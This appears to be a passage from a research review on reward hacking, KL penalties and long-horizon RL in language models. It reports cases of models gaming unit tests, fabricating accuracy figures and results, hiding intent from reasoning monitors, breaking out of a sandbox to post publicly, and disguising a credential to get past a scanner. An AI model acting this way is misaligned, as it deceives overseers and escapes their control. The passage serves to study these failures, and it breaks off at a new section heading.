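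Random noise in the scores is also fairly harmless. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. A response that the proxy scores two points above average has an expected true reward one point above average. Half the apparent gain is luck, but a higher proxy score still means a better response on average. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of error alone could not have produced the decline they saw. Some of the errors must have been concentrated in the responses that optimization favors.

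Such errors are nearly impossible to rule out. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites a 2022 result showing that, except in trivial cases, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. No unit test or reward model meets that standard. The practical question is whether training reaches the policies that the proxy ranks wrongly.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports RL on Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both images and text. In a test on questions about charts, a reward that covered only the format of the answer rose 4.7-fold during training, while accuracy rose only 1.1-fold. When the reward also took the answer into account, each unit of reward brought more than four times as much accuracy as it did with the format-only reward.

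### What a KL penalty can prevent

Gao and colleagues also tested whether a KL penalty improves this trade-off, and in their setup it did not. Whatever the penalty's weight, the true score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty kept the model from moving as far, much as ending the run early would have. At a given distance, models trained with the penalty had higher proxy scores but no better true scores. The researchers caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

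Wang and colleagues make a similar criticism in their work on robust RL. A penalty limits how far a developer optimizes the proxy, but it leaves the proxy's errors in place and blocks some real improvement. They propose changing the reward itself. In their tests, a standard method that maximizes the worst plausible score reached a peak true reward of only 0.79, compared with 1.20 for ordinary PPO. Their own method beat both. It minimizes regret, the gap between the chosen policy and the best policy under the same plausible reward.

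Stopping early helps only if small moves do little damage. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this condition can fail when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) In the example below, the probability of an error is inversely proportional to the square of its size.

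| Score of the faulty response | Probability under the reference | Probability after training | Gain in average reward | KL from the reference (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.00015 |

Both policies gain 10 points of average reward, but the one that relies on the more extreme error receives a much smaller penalty. If the errors are extreme enough, a policy can gain any amount of reward with a KL divergence close to zero. In practice it is about as useful as the reference model, because it very rarely behaves differently.

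When errors are light-tailed and independent of real quality, Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the penalty increases real quality without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper bound. They also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They searched for token sequences with high scores, but using the best one in 1% of responses would have taken about 13 nats and added less than 0.03 to the average reward. However, they doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice, and they note that the policy a real run finds depends on the details of training.

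A bounded reward rules out this failure. A unit test that gives a reward of either 0 or 1 can't be wrong by more than 1, so the theorem is less of a concern for most verifiable rewards than for rewards without a ceiling, such as a program's measured speed or the money an agent earns. But a bounded reward can still score an exploit as highly as an honest solution, as in the earlier programming example.

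In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that the reference model is part of the problem. Developers use it as a stand-in for what trustworthy people would do, but it only predicts people. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor can't rule much out, so it gives some probability to actions those people would never take. If it gives a one-in-a-thousand chance to such an action, a policy that copies the predictor has zero KL divergence from the predictor but infinite KL divergence from the people.

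Their main theorem concerns an ideal predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and favors short ones. One such explanation is that people behave normally until some new kind of event occurs and then do whatever maximizes reward. Data from before the event fit this explanation as well as they fit the ordinary one. If it takes 100 more bits to write down than the ordinary one, an agent can follow it for the rest of its life while diverging from the predictor by a total of about 69 nats. The drift in style in the earlier example of a long response amounts to 600 nats. More training data helps only by including the simple kinds of event, so that they are no longer new, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

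Real language models are not ideal predictors, and the researchers consider current systems too weak to show the full failure. They found a milder version when they used RL to train a model with a penalty for diverging from Mixtral-8x7B, an open pretrained model. Mixtral rarely assigned very low probability to simple behaviors, and the trained model exploited this, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. They propose using a reference model that asks for help when it is unsure, but no practical version exists yet.

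### Reward hacking in frontier models

Most of these results involve learned reward models and single answers. Frontier training now relies heavily on tasks in which agents write code and run tests. The flaws in these tasks' rewards are bugs and loopholes that an agent can find by exploring its environment.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, describe an RL run at OpenAI on a model more advanced than o3-mini. The model had to add features to code so that all the unit tests passed. It discovered two general tricks. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an error that made the testing software skip them. Both tricks came to affect nearly every training environment. Use of each trick dropped quickly after the team fixed the bugs that allowed it.

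Other exploits worked only on particular problems. The model wrote empty functions where tests were weak, decompiled leftover files that contained the reference solution, and built a fake version of a software library to replace its checking functions. The team found many of these exploits by having GPT-4o read the model's reasoning. This monitoring caught 95% of cases of the two general tricks, compared with 60% when GPT-4o saw only the model's actions. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) also reports that penalizing the model for reasoning about exploits mostly taught it to hide its intent.

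Baker and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment with a less advanced agent. The agent could edit the tests, but they told it not to. They counted a solution as cheating if it failed once they restored the original tests. Cheating rose steadily during training. They also report that agents found more complex hacks as OpenAI scaled up RL, but they call this evidence anecdotal. The larger RL runs also came with better models and new environments, so the added RL may not be the only cause.

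Learning to hack a reward may affect a model's behavior beyond the tasks it was trained on. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) summarizes a 2025 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with RL in coding environments similar to those Anthropic uses in production. After the model learned to hack, it also behaved badly in some unrelated evaluations, including acts resembling sabotage and faking agreement with its training goals. Some countermeasures reduced these effects. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, has since examined the same question outside a production setting. The institute released its models and code so that others can check the results.

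Cheating has also become common enough to interfere with measurement. When METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

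METR tried to estimate Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that Sol completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the tests' reliable range |

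METR considers none of these estimates robust. It did not publish Sol's cheating rate as a percentage, and it notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can change how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions. There is some confirmation from OpenAI, which acknowledged in documentation quoted by R&D World that Sol sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

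Sol's record doesn't show that RL caused the cheating. METR compared finished products, which differ in pretraining, RL environments and other development choices. Separating these causes requires tests on models that share a starting point.

### Does more RL on the same model produce more hacking?

Several experiments have measured hacking before and after RL on the same starting model.

| Starting model | Study | Before RL | After RL |
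| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 Base | Thaman | 0.6% (V3, a differently trained sibling) | 13.9% (R1-Zero) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | *Countdown-Code* | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | *Countdown-Code* | 3% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | *Countdown-Code* | 3% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Khursheed and colleagues | 3% | 38% |

The DeepSeek comparison involves by far the largest models. Thaman gave 13 models from four companies tasks in data processing, file reconstruction and program optimization, all of which had honest solutions as well as shortcuts. One task was to train and evaluate a classifier. R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions, noticed that it never loaded the classifier, and handed in an empty file with made-up accuracy figures. In its reasoning, the model explained this as a way to deliver a valid submission in the time available.

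V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining, but R1-Zero also skipped the instruction tuning that V3 received, so Thaman calls the comparison observational and doesn't attribute the whole gap to RL. The sample is also small. Each model attempted 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of one to seven tasks, or 180 tasks if every task in a chain counts separately. On that count, the two rates correspond to 1 exploit for V3 and 25 for R1-Zero.

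*Countdown-Code* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison with smaller models. The models trained on a number puzzle in a setting that allowed cheating. The table gives their hacking rates on HumanEval, an ordinary programming test, so the increases show that the habit carried over to a different kind of task. Before RL, all three models also trained on example solutions, which accounts for part of the increase in the two Qwen2.5 models. Qwen3-8B's 3% was measured after this stage, so its rise to 17% happened during RL.

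In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in coding environments with known loopholes. Its hacking rate rose from 3% to 38% on tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that the only way to pass is to cheat. The rate rose only slightly on two other evaluations.

Almost all of these models already cheated occasionally before RL, so the results fit the local view, in which RL amplifies what a model already does. Raising the cheating rate from 3% to 38% also requires a KL divergence from the starting model of only about 0.7 nats on such tasks, so a penalty as weak as the one DeepSeek used would barely discourage it.

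The table compares only the start and end of training, so it doesn't show whether hacking keeps rising as a developer adds compute. The best direct test suggests that it can stop. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), models trained on relatively easy coding problems hacked less than usual. To check whether these models were only learning more slowly, the researchers extended training from 400 steps to 800. Neither the hacking rate nor real performance changed significantly.

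A plateau makes sense for methods such as GRPO, which provide no training signal from a problem once every attempt at it passes, whether honestly or by cheating. More RL on the same problems then adds little hacking or skill. But developers who want further gains have to supply new, harder problems, which seem to bring more hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on text-based games with built-in cheats, and most cheated more as the games got harder. Thaman found that even models with almost no exploits on the standard tasks exploited harder versions more often.

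Harder tasks can lead to more hacking because honest solutions can become rarer than exploits, as in the earlier programming example. A more capable model should therefore hack less on any fixed set of problems, but its developer will usually train it on harder ones.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on when hacking starts. It covers 325 RL runs with Qwen3 models of 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, using programming problems with one of two loopholes. For each run, they recorded the onset of hacking, the first step at which at least half of the attempts cheated. Onset varied widely among runs that started from the same model, depending on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts per problem. Models that cheated more at the start did not always reach onset sooner.

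More attempts per problem made hacking start earlier, as expected if a rare exploit has to turn up before RL can reinforce it. Moving from easy problems to hard ones also made hacking worse, perhaps because the model met the hard problems when it still rarely found honest solutions to them. Chance also had a large effect. When the researchers used five real runs to predict the typical onset of hacking in other runs of the same recipe, their predictions were off by 24% on average.

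More RL on a given model usually leads to more hacking if the environment has a loophole the model can find, at least until the model has learned what it can from the problems. Total RL compute alone predicts hacking poorly, since two runs of the same size can end up with very different hacking rates. A direct answer for the largest models would require tracking hacking over a full frontier run while holding the environments constant, and none of these experiments does that.

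### What brings the rate down

Fixing the environment has the clearest effect. Thaman closed off shortcuts, for example by removing files that contained precomputed answers. This cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 88%, without lowering the task success rate. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had copied the answer from such a file in two steps, but once it lost access to the file, it solved the task as intended. The models had not changed, so a falling hack rate can simply mean that there is less to exploit.

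RL doesn't always leave a model with a high exploit rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no exploits in Thaman's main results, although Anthropic very probably used a good deal of RL to train it. This fits the view that the environments and the rest of post-training matter as much as the amount of RL, but outsiders can't tell which of Anthropic's choices explain the result.

However, repairs may not keep pace with training. Deng and colleagues cite a 2026 report from Anthropic that hacks and loopholes had begun to appear faster than anyone could filter or fix them. They also point to the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face as a sign that developers can't close every loophole in advance. Their own approach is to train on the same problems in a safer order. They fitted a simple simulator to a few small runs, used it to search for better orderings, and confirmed the choice with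 real training. The chosen orderings nearly doubled the number of training steps before hacking took over.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, telling the models to follow the rules reduced cheating but did not end it. Models that kept a memory from one game to the next tended to keep cheating once they had started.

Khursheed and colleagues tested a stronger measure, training a model's character before the risky RL begins. They used synthetic documents, example answers and RL to teach gpt-oss-20b a written set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations. The resulting models still learned to hack when later RL rewarded it, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following the rules. Some of the effect of the character training lasted, since these models hacked less than the original on short writing tasks unlike the coding environments.

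The delay was clearer in a second experiment, in which the researchers rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of the requests and the character-trained models to 60%. After 120 steps, the rates were about the same. In 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models reasoned that their rules did not apply, for example because a homemade blade was only a small weapon, compared with 34% for the original model.

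Character training also made the remaining hacks harder to catch. After RL in the coding environments, monitors flagged a smaller share of hacks by the character-trained models than by the original model. A developer that relied on those monitors would overestimate how much character training had helped. Similarly, METR might worry more about a successor to Sol that appeared to cheat much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. It found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had noticed and reported it.

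## What changes when models are trained on longer tasks?

Longer training tasks let a model move further from its starting behavior, but they also give the developer less information per unit of compute for shaping that behavior. When only the final result earns reward, long tasks favor models that keep trying after something blocks them. In July 2026, OpenAI described this kind of persistence in a model it had trained for long-running work. OpenAI's existing tests had missed the failures that followed.

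Outside testers estimate the length of tasks a model can complete, which is easily confused with the length of tasks it trains on. Only developers know the length of the training tasks, and they disclose little about it.

### The length of task a model can complete

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then runs each AI agent six times per task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the point at which that chance is one half. In January 2026, METR (2026) published these estimates, among others:

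| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

In these data the horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. In March 2026, METR corrected a modeling mistake, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a human eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated how long the others take.

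The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), carried the uncertainty about how long tasks take humans through the whole calculation. The doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Horizons are also easier to extend at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the progress between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was therefore easier than it appears from their horizons.

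METR released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the update as evidence that models are improving rapidly and that their improvement is getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Cheating also makes improvement harder to measure, as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

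Horizons look much shorter on real work than in METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam calculates from company data that AI models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was about 4 hours. Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and they can take far longer than the specialists who normally do such work.

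A time horizon also differs from the time an agent spends working, as METR stresses, because agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's time horizon can grow even if its training tasks don't get longer. Suppose a task consists of many steps that must all succeed. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. At 99.5%, it has an even chance of completing 138. Training on short tasks could produce that improvement in per-step accuracy.

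### The length of task in training

An episode is one attempt at a training task, from the prompt to the final score. In early 2025, DeepSeek let its models write up to 32,768 tokens per answer. The model in *DeepSeek-V3.2* can take in 128,000 tokens at once, and DeepSeek trained it with RL on coding and search tasks that use tools.

According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor first extended its model's context, the text the model can take into account at once, to 256,000 tokens. During RL, an episode can also continue past a single context. The model summarizes its work so far and starts again from the summary, often several times on hard problems. Long tasks can involve hundreds of tool calls. In the later stages of training, Cursor gave more weight to harder problems, which it identified partly by how many turns earlier attempts had taken.

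These figures are mostly upper limits. A typical episode may be much shorter, and in agent tasks tool output takes up part of the context. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, estimated in a June 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that developers across the industry were running RL over attempts of a week at most. He expects such training to teach models to seek short-term reward, not to form ambitious long-term goals.

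Developers might not need long episodes if skills from short tasks carried over to long ones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that they carry over well. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that a model can get worse if it trains on short contexts and then has to work with long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that RL on short tasks doesn't fully generalize to long ones, though he concedes that he may be reading too much into it. Amodei was talking about context length, so his remark is weak evidence about RL. If Patel is right, developers who want models to handle longer tasks will have to train them on longer episodes.

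### Small changes add up

The KL divergence over a whole attempt is the sum of the divergences at each token:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_t E[KL(π(·|h_t) ‖ π_ref(·|h_t))]

Here h_t is everything in the model's context before token t, and E is the average over the trained model's own attempts. Only tokens that the model writes add to the sum, because a tool returns the same output to the trained model as it would to the reference model.

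The table assumes a constant drift of 0.001 nats per token. Its last column gives the most information pass-or-fail scores could supply per million tokens the model writes.

| Tokens the model writes per attempt | KL for the whole attempt (nats) | Maximum bits of reward per million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 32,000 | 32 | 31 |
| 256,000 | 256 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

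A typical attempt is about 2.7 times as likely under the trained model as under the reference model at 1 nat, and about 80 trillion times as likely at 32 nats. A change too small to notice in a single reply can therefore produce long attempts that the reference model would essentially never make.

However, the total doesn't show whether anything important has changed. A slightly different writing style could account for all 1,000 nats in the last row. But suppose an agent faces ten key decisions during a million-token task, and training raises the probability of a particular choice at each one from 1% to 99%. The reference model would make all ten choices about once in 10²⁰ attempts, while the trained model would make them about 90% of the time. These changes add only about 45 nats to the total divergence, or 0.000045 nats per token.

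A KL penalty with a fixed weight β limits a policy's total divergence from the reference model. If the reward is between 0 and 1, diverging can raise it by at most 1, so a policy with a penalty above 1 does worse than the reference model. The best policy's divergence therefore can't exceed 1/β. At β = 0.001, that limit is 1,000 nats, which allows an average of 1 nat per token in a 1,000-token answer but only 0.001 nats per token in a million-token task.

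The same β therefore restricts each token more as tasks get longer. If a model's style drifts by 0.02 nats per token, as in the earlier example of a long response, the penalty on a million-token attempt is 20, which is 20 times the largest possible reward. A developer would have to suppress the drift, lower β or remove the penalty. By this arithmetic, longer tasks give developers another reason to weaken the penalty.

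### How little a final score teaches

A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt was. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information is:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This equals 1 bit when p is one half, 0.08 bits when p is 1%, and 0.01 bits when p is 0.1%. A million-token RL episode supplies at most one bit, while pretraining on the same number of tokens supplies far more. OpenAI's recent pretrained models have a log-perplexity of roughly 0.8 nats, or about 1.15 bits, per token on the company's code, so a million tokens of that code contain over a million bits that the models could not predict, though much of that is arbitrary detail.

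Toby Ord made this comparison in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) and estimated that moving from pretraining to RL cuts the information a model can learn from per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. The factor grows as tasks get longer. In *RL Is Even More Information Inefficient Than You Thought* (2025), Patel added that low success rates make the problem worse, as the formula shows. Long tasks tend to have both problems, because models also fail them more often.

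The score also doesn't show which action earned it. Cursor applies the final reward to every token the model wrote during the attempt, including its summaries. This helps train the model to write summaries that preserve the right information. But if one decision out of 500 determined the result, training reinforces or discourages the other 499 just as strongly. These undeserved updates average out only over many attempts, and the number of attempts needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of decisions.

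Some training formulas also penalize each token less in a long failed attempt than in a short one. DeepSeek averages V3.2's training objective over the tokens in each attempt, so each token in a failed attempt of 100,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a failed attempt of 10,000. DeepSeek adds a length penalty to the reward for reasoning and agent tasks. Cursor dropped the averaging because it biases the model's output length.

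Patel's later essay also describes a practical limit. To find out which action worked, a developer needs to run many attempts from identical starting conditions. Coding tasks allow this, because a thousand agents can each work in their own copy of the same software project. Nobody can rerun an election or the founding of a company this way, and the outcome might take years to arrive. Patel thinks this limit also helps explain why AI has been slow to learn to use ordinary websites. Success there is easy to check, but a store would block a thousand agents practicing its checkout.

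Long episodes slow training even where copies are possible. In the earlier example of clipping, a token with a probability of one in a million needed 76 rounds of training to become likely. If each round had to wait for week-long attempts to finish, those 76 rounds would take almost a year and a half. Developers can avoid some of the wait by training asynchronously, but the model then learns from attempts by older versions of itself.

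Developers can get more information from each episode in several ways. They can score steps along the way. A task with 50 separately checked milestones could supply up to 50 bits instead of one, and a missed milestone shows roughly where the attempt went wrong. Written feedback can provide even more information, because a reviewer can identify the faulty line and suggest a correction, which the model can then learn to produce. Developers can also build better environments, with tasks that the model solves about half the time and tests that give partial credit. Cursor already adds rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as making a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. But every added score is another proxy that a model might learn to exploit.

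A low bit count does not rule out large changes in behavior, because a small amount of information can select among things the model already knows how to do. Picking one strategy out of a thousand takes only about 10 bits. This fits the view that RL mostly brings out existing abilities. Cursor's measurements of its own model, Composer 2, are some evidence that sparse rewards work on long coding tasks. During RL, the model improved both its average score and its best score over several attempts on held-out problems, without the trade-off that Yue and colleagues found.

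The two effects in the table don't cancel out, because the limit on information restricts how precisely a reward can shape a model but not how much the model can change. Noise also changes the model, as when one good decision leads to success and training reinforces hundreds of irrelevant actions along with it.

### Why rewarding the result favors persistence

When the reward is pass-or-fail and there is no penalty for trying, training favors continuing even after an agent reaches an obstacle that it can't get past by permitted means. The agent scores 0 if it stops and reports the problem, but its expected score is above 0 if it keeps trying and has any chance of passing the final check. An agent with a 10% chance of success per try will succeed at least once in 20 tries 88% of the time.

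Training also rewards a passing result regardless of how the model reached it. Suppose the model stops at a blocked action in 15 of 16 attempts, but in the other it finds a way around the block and passes the final test. Only that attempt scores above the group's average, so training reinforces everything the model did in it, including the workaround. The model is more likely to find a workaround during a longer task. If each step has a 0.1% chance of turning one up, the model will find one in about 1% of 10-step tasks and about 39% of 500-step tasks.

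A length penalty makes extra effort costly, but the cost can be small where persistence matters most. Cursor's penalty for an attempt of length x is

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

where x combines tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. The cost of one more unit of effort is (1 + kx)^(−q). With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, the hundredth unit costs a tenth as much as the first. Cursor chose this shape because users notice extra effort more on easy requests. It also makes it relatively cheap for an agent to keep going once it has already worked for a long time.

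OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, designed to work on its own for very long periods, whose behavior fits this reasoning. Earlier models typically stopped and returned to the user when they ran into the limits of a sandbox (a restricted computing environment), but this model often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

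In one case, OpenAI had the model compete on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement. It was told to post the result only to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system, but the benchmark's instructions called for a submission on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then submitted its work to GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later record-setting entries credited it.

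In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to the problem it was working on, and it tried to retrieve them from the grading system. A scanner detected an access credential in its first attempt and blocked it. The model then split the credential into two pieces, disguised them, and reassembled them only when the program ran. It wrote, both in its reasoning and in comments to the user, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. OpenAI concluded that each action in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the result.

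OpenAI paused internal access to the model and turned the observed failures into new tests. It also added a monitor that reviews a session as a whole and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. One missed action was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before it ran. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

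OpenAI gives no failure rates and doesn't compare versions of the model trained on tasks of different lengths, so the cases don't show that long episodes caused the persistence. Some failures also had a simpler cause, forgetting a rule, which needs a different remedy from working out how to evade one. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and that training them to remember kept them within bounds for longer.

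### Limiting how far ahead training reaches

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google DeepMind, proposed changing the training itself with a method called *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). Ordinary RL credits an action with the rewards that follow it, however much later, while MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgment of whether it looks like a good step toward the goal. The overseer can think ahead, but the model gains nothing from later consequences that the overseer did not foresee and approve.

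The MONA paper tested its method in three environments. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, with a reward for passing its own tests. Ordinary RL taught it to write tests that were easy to pass, so the reward rose while the programs got worse. With MONA, the model got no later reward for making the tests easier, and its programs were better. In another environment, a language model summarized a loan application and then made a decision based on the summary. It was supposed to leave certain information out of the summary, but ordinary RL taught it to include that information in a hidden form, which MONA prevented.

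The third environment was a simple grid in which an agent earned reward for pushing boxes into a hole. The designers wanted it to push in only one, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent trained with ordinary RL learned to block the camera with one box and then push in others, while the agent trained with MONA pushed in a single box. Both language-model environments had only two steps, so the results are limited evidence about tasks with hundreds of tool calls. MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that earn their reward within a single step.

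The main drawback of MONA is weaker performance. An overseer, human or automated, has to judge every step, and the model can learn a long-term strategy only if the overseer recognizes the value of each part. A model trained this way would have no incentive to break out of a sandbox for a later reward unless the overseer approved of that step. But it would also miss good strategies that look pointless until they succeed, and a developer may want those from a long-running model. The model in OpenAI's report had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known open problem in mathematics. To train such a model with MONA, a developer would need an overseer that could recognize a promising step toward a solution nobody had yet found.

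## What do more inference compute and more autonomous agents add after training?

Developers and users can apply optimization pressure after training by having a model make many attempts and keeping the ones that score well. If the attempts are independent answers to one prompt, the selected answers move away from the model's usual behavior only slowly as the number of attempts grows. Agents can move much further from it because they see the results of their attempts, build on partial successes and sometimes pass findings to each other. Companies are running more agents for longer, and people probably check a smaller share of what those agents do, although nearly all the figures come from the companies.

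### Choosing the best of many answers

Best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. To see how far this moves the output from the reference model, rank all of that model's possible answers by score. Let u be the probability that a random answer scores no higher than a given one. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers falls below a given u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

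KL(best-of-n ‖ π_ref) = log n − (n − 1)/n

Gao and colleagues, like many other researchers, treated this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper limit. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when the n draws are unlikely to include the same answer twice.

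Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of n answers beats a single random answer at most n/(n + 1) of the time.

| Answers drawn | Maximum KL from the reference (nats) | Maximum win rate against one random answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.6 | 80% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 99.9999% |

Going from 64 answers to a million takes over 15,000 times as much computation and adds less than 10 nats. This slow growth is the main reason to regard sampling as a mild form of search. Best-of-n also can't make any answer more than n times as likely as it is in a single draw, because the answer has to appear in one of the n draws. If the reference model produces an exploit once in a trillion attempts, a system that picks the best of a million answers will return it at most once in a million uses. Reinforcement learning (RL) has no such cap, since it can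 make a rare response nearly certain once the model has found it.

Mild search can still be enough to find a flaw in the scoring. In the earlier example of a flawed checker, a failed solution scores 0, an honest one 1 and an exploit 2. Best-of-n then gives these results:

| Answers drawn | Fails | Honest | Exploit | KL from the reference (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0 |
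| 16 | 0.182 | 0.802 | 0.016 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 0.001 | 0.937 | 0.062 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | under 0.001 | 0.368 | 0.632 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 6.9 |

The system almost always returns an honest solution when it chooses from 64 answers, but it returns the exploit more often than not when it chooses from 1,000, even though the model has had no further training. If the exploit and the honest solution earned the same score and the system broke ties at random, it would return one exploit for every 100 honest solutions, however many answers it had to choose from.

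The divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π), is much larger. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives its upper limit as n − 1 − log n, which is about 59 nats for 64 answers. It is large because the system almost never returns the low-scoring answers that the reference model often writes. After RL, a large divergence in this direction would suggest that the model had lost some of its earlier abilities. Best-of-n doesn't change the weights, so the model loses no abilities, and sampling a single answer restores its original behavior.

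Developers can make the change permanent by training a model on the selected answers. Beirami and colleagues mention that Meta did this with Llama 2. They also cite work in which people used best-of-n to get past a model's safety training.

### Attempts that build on each other

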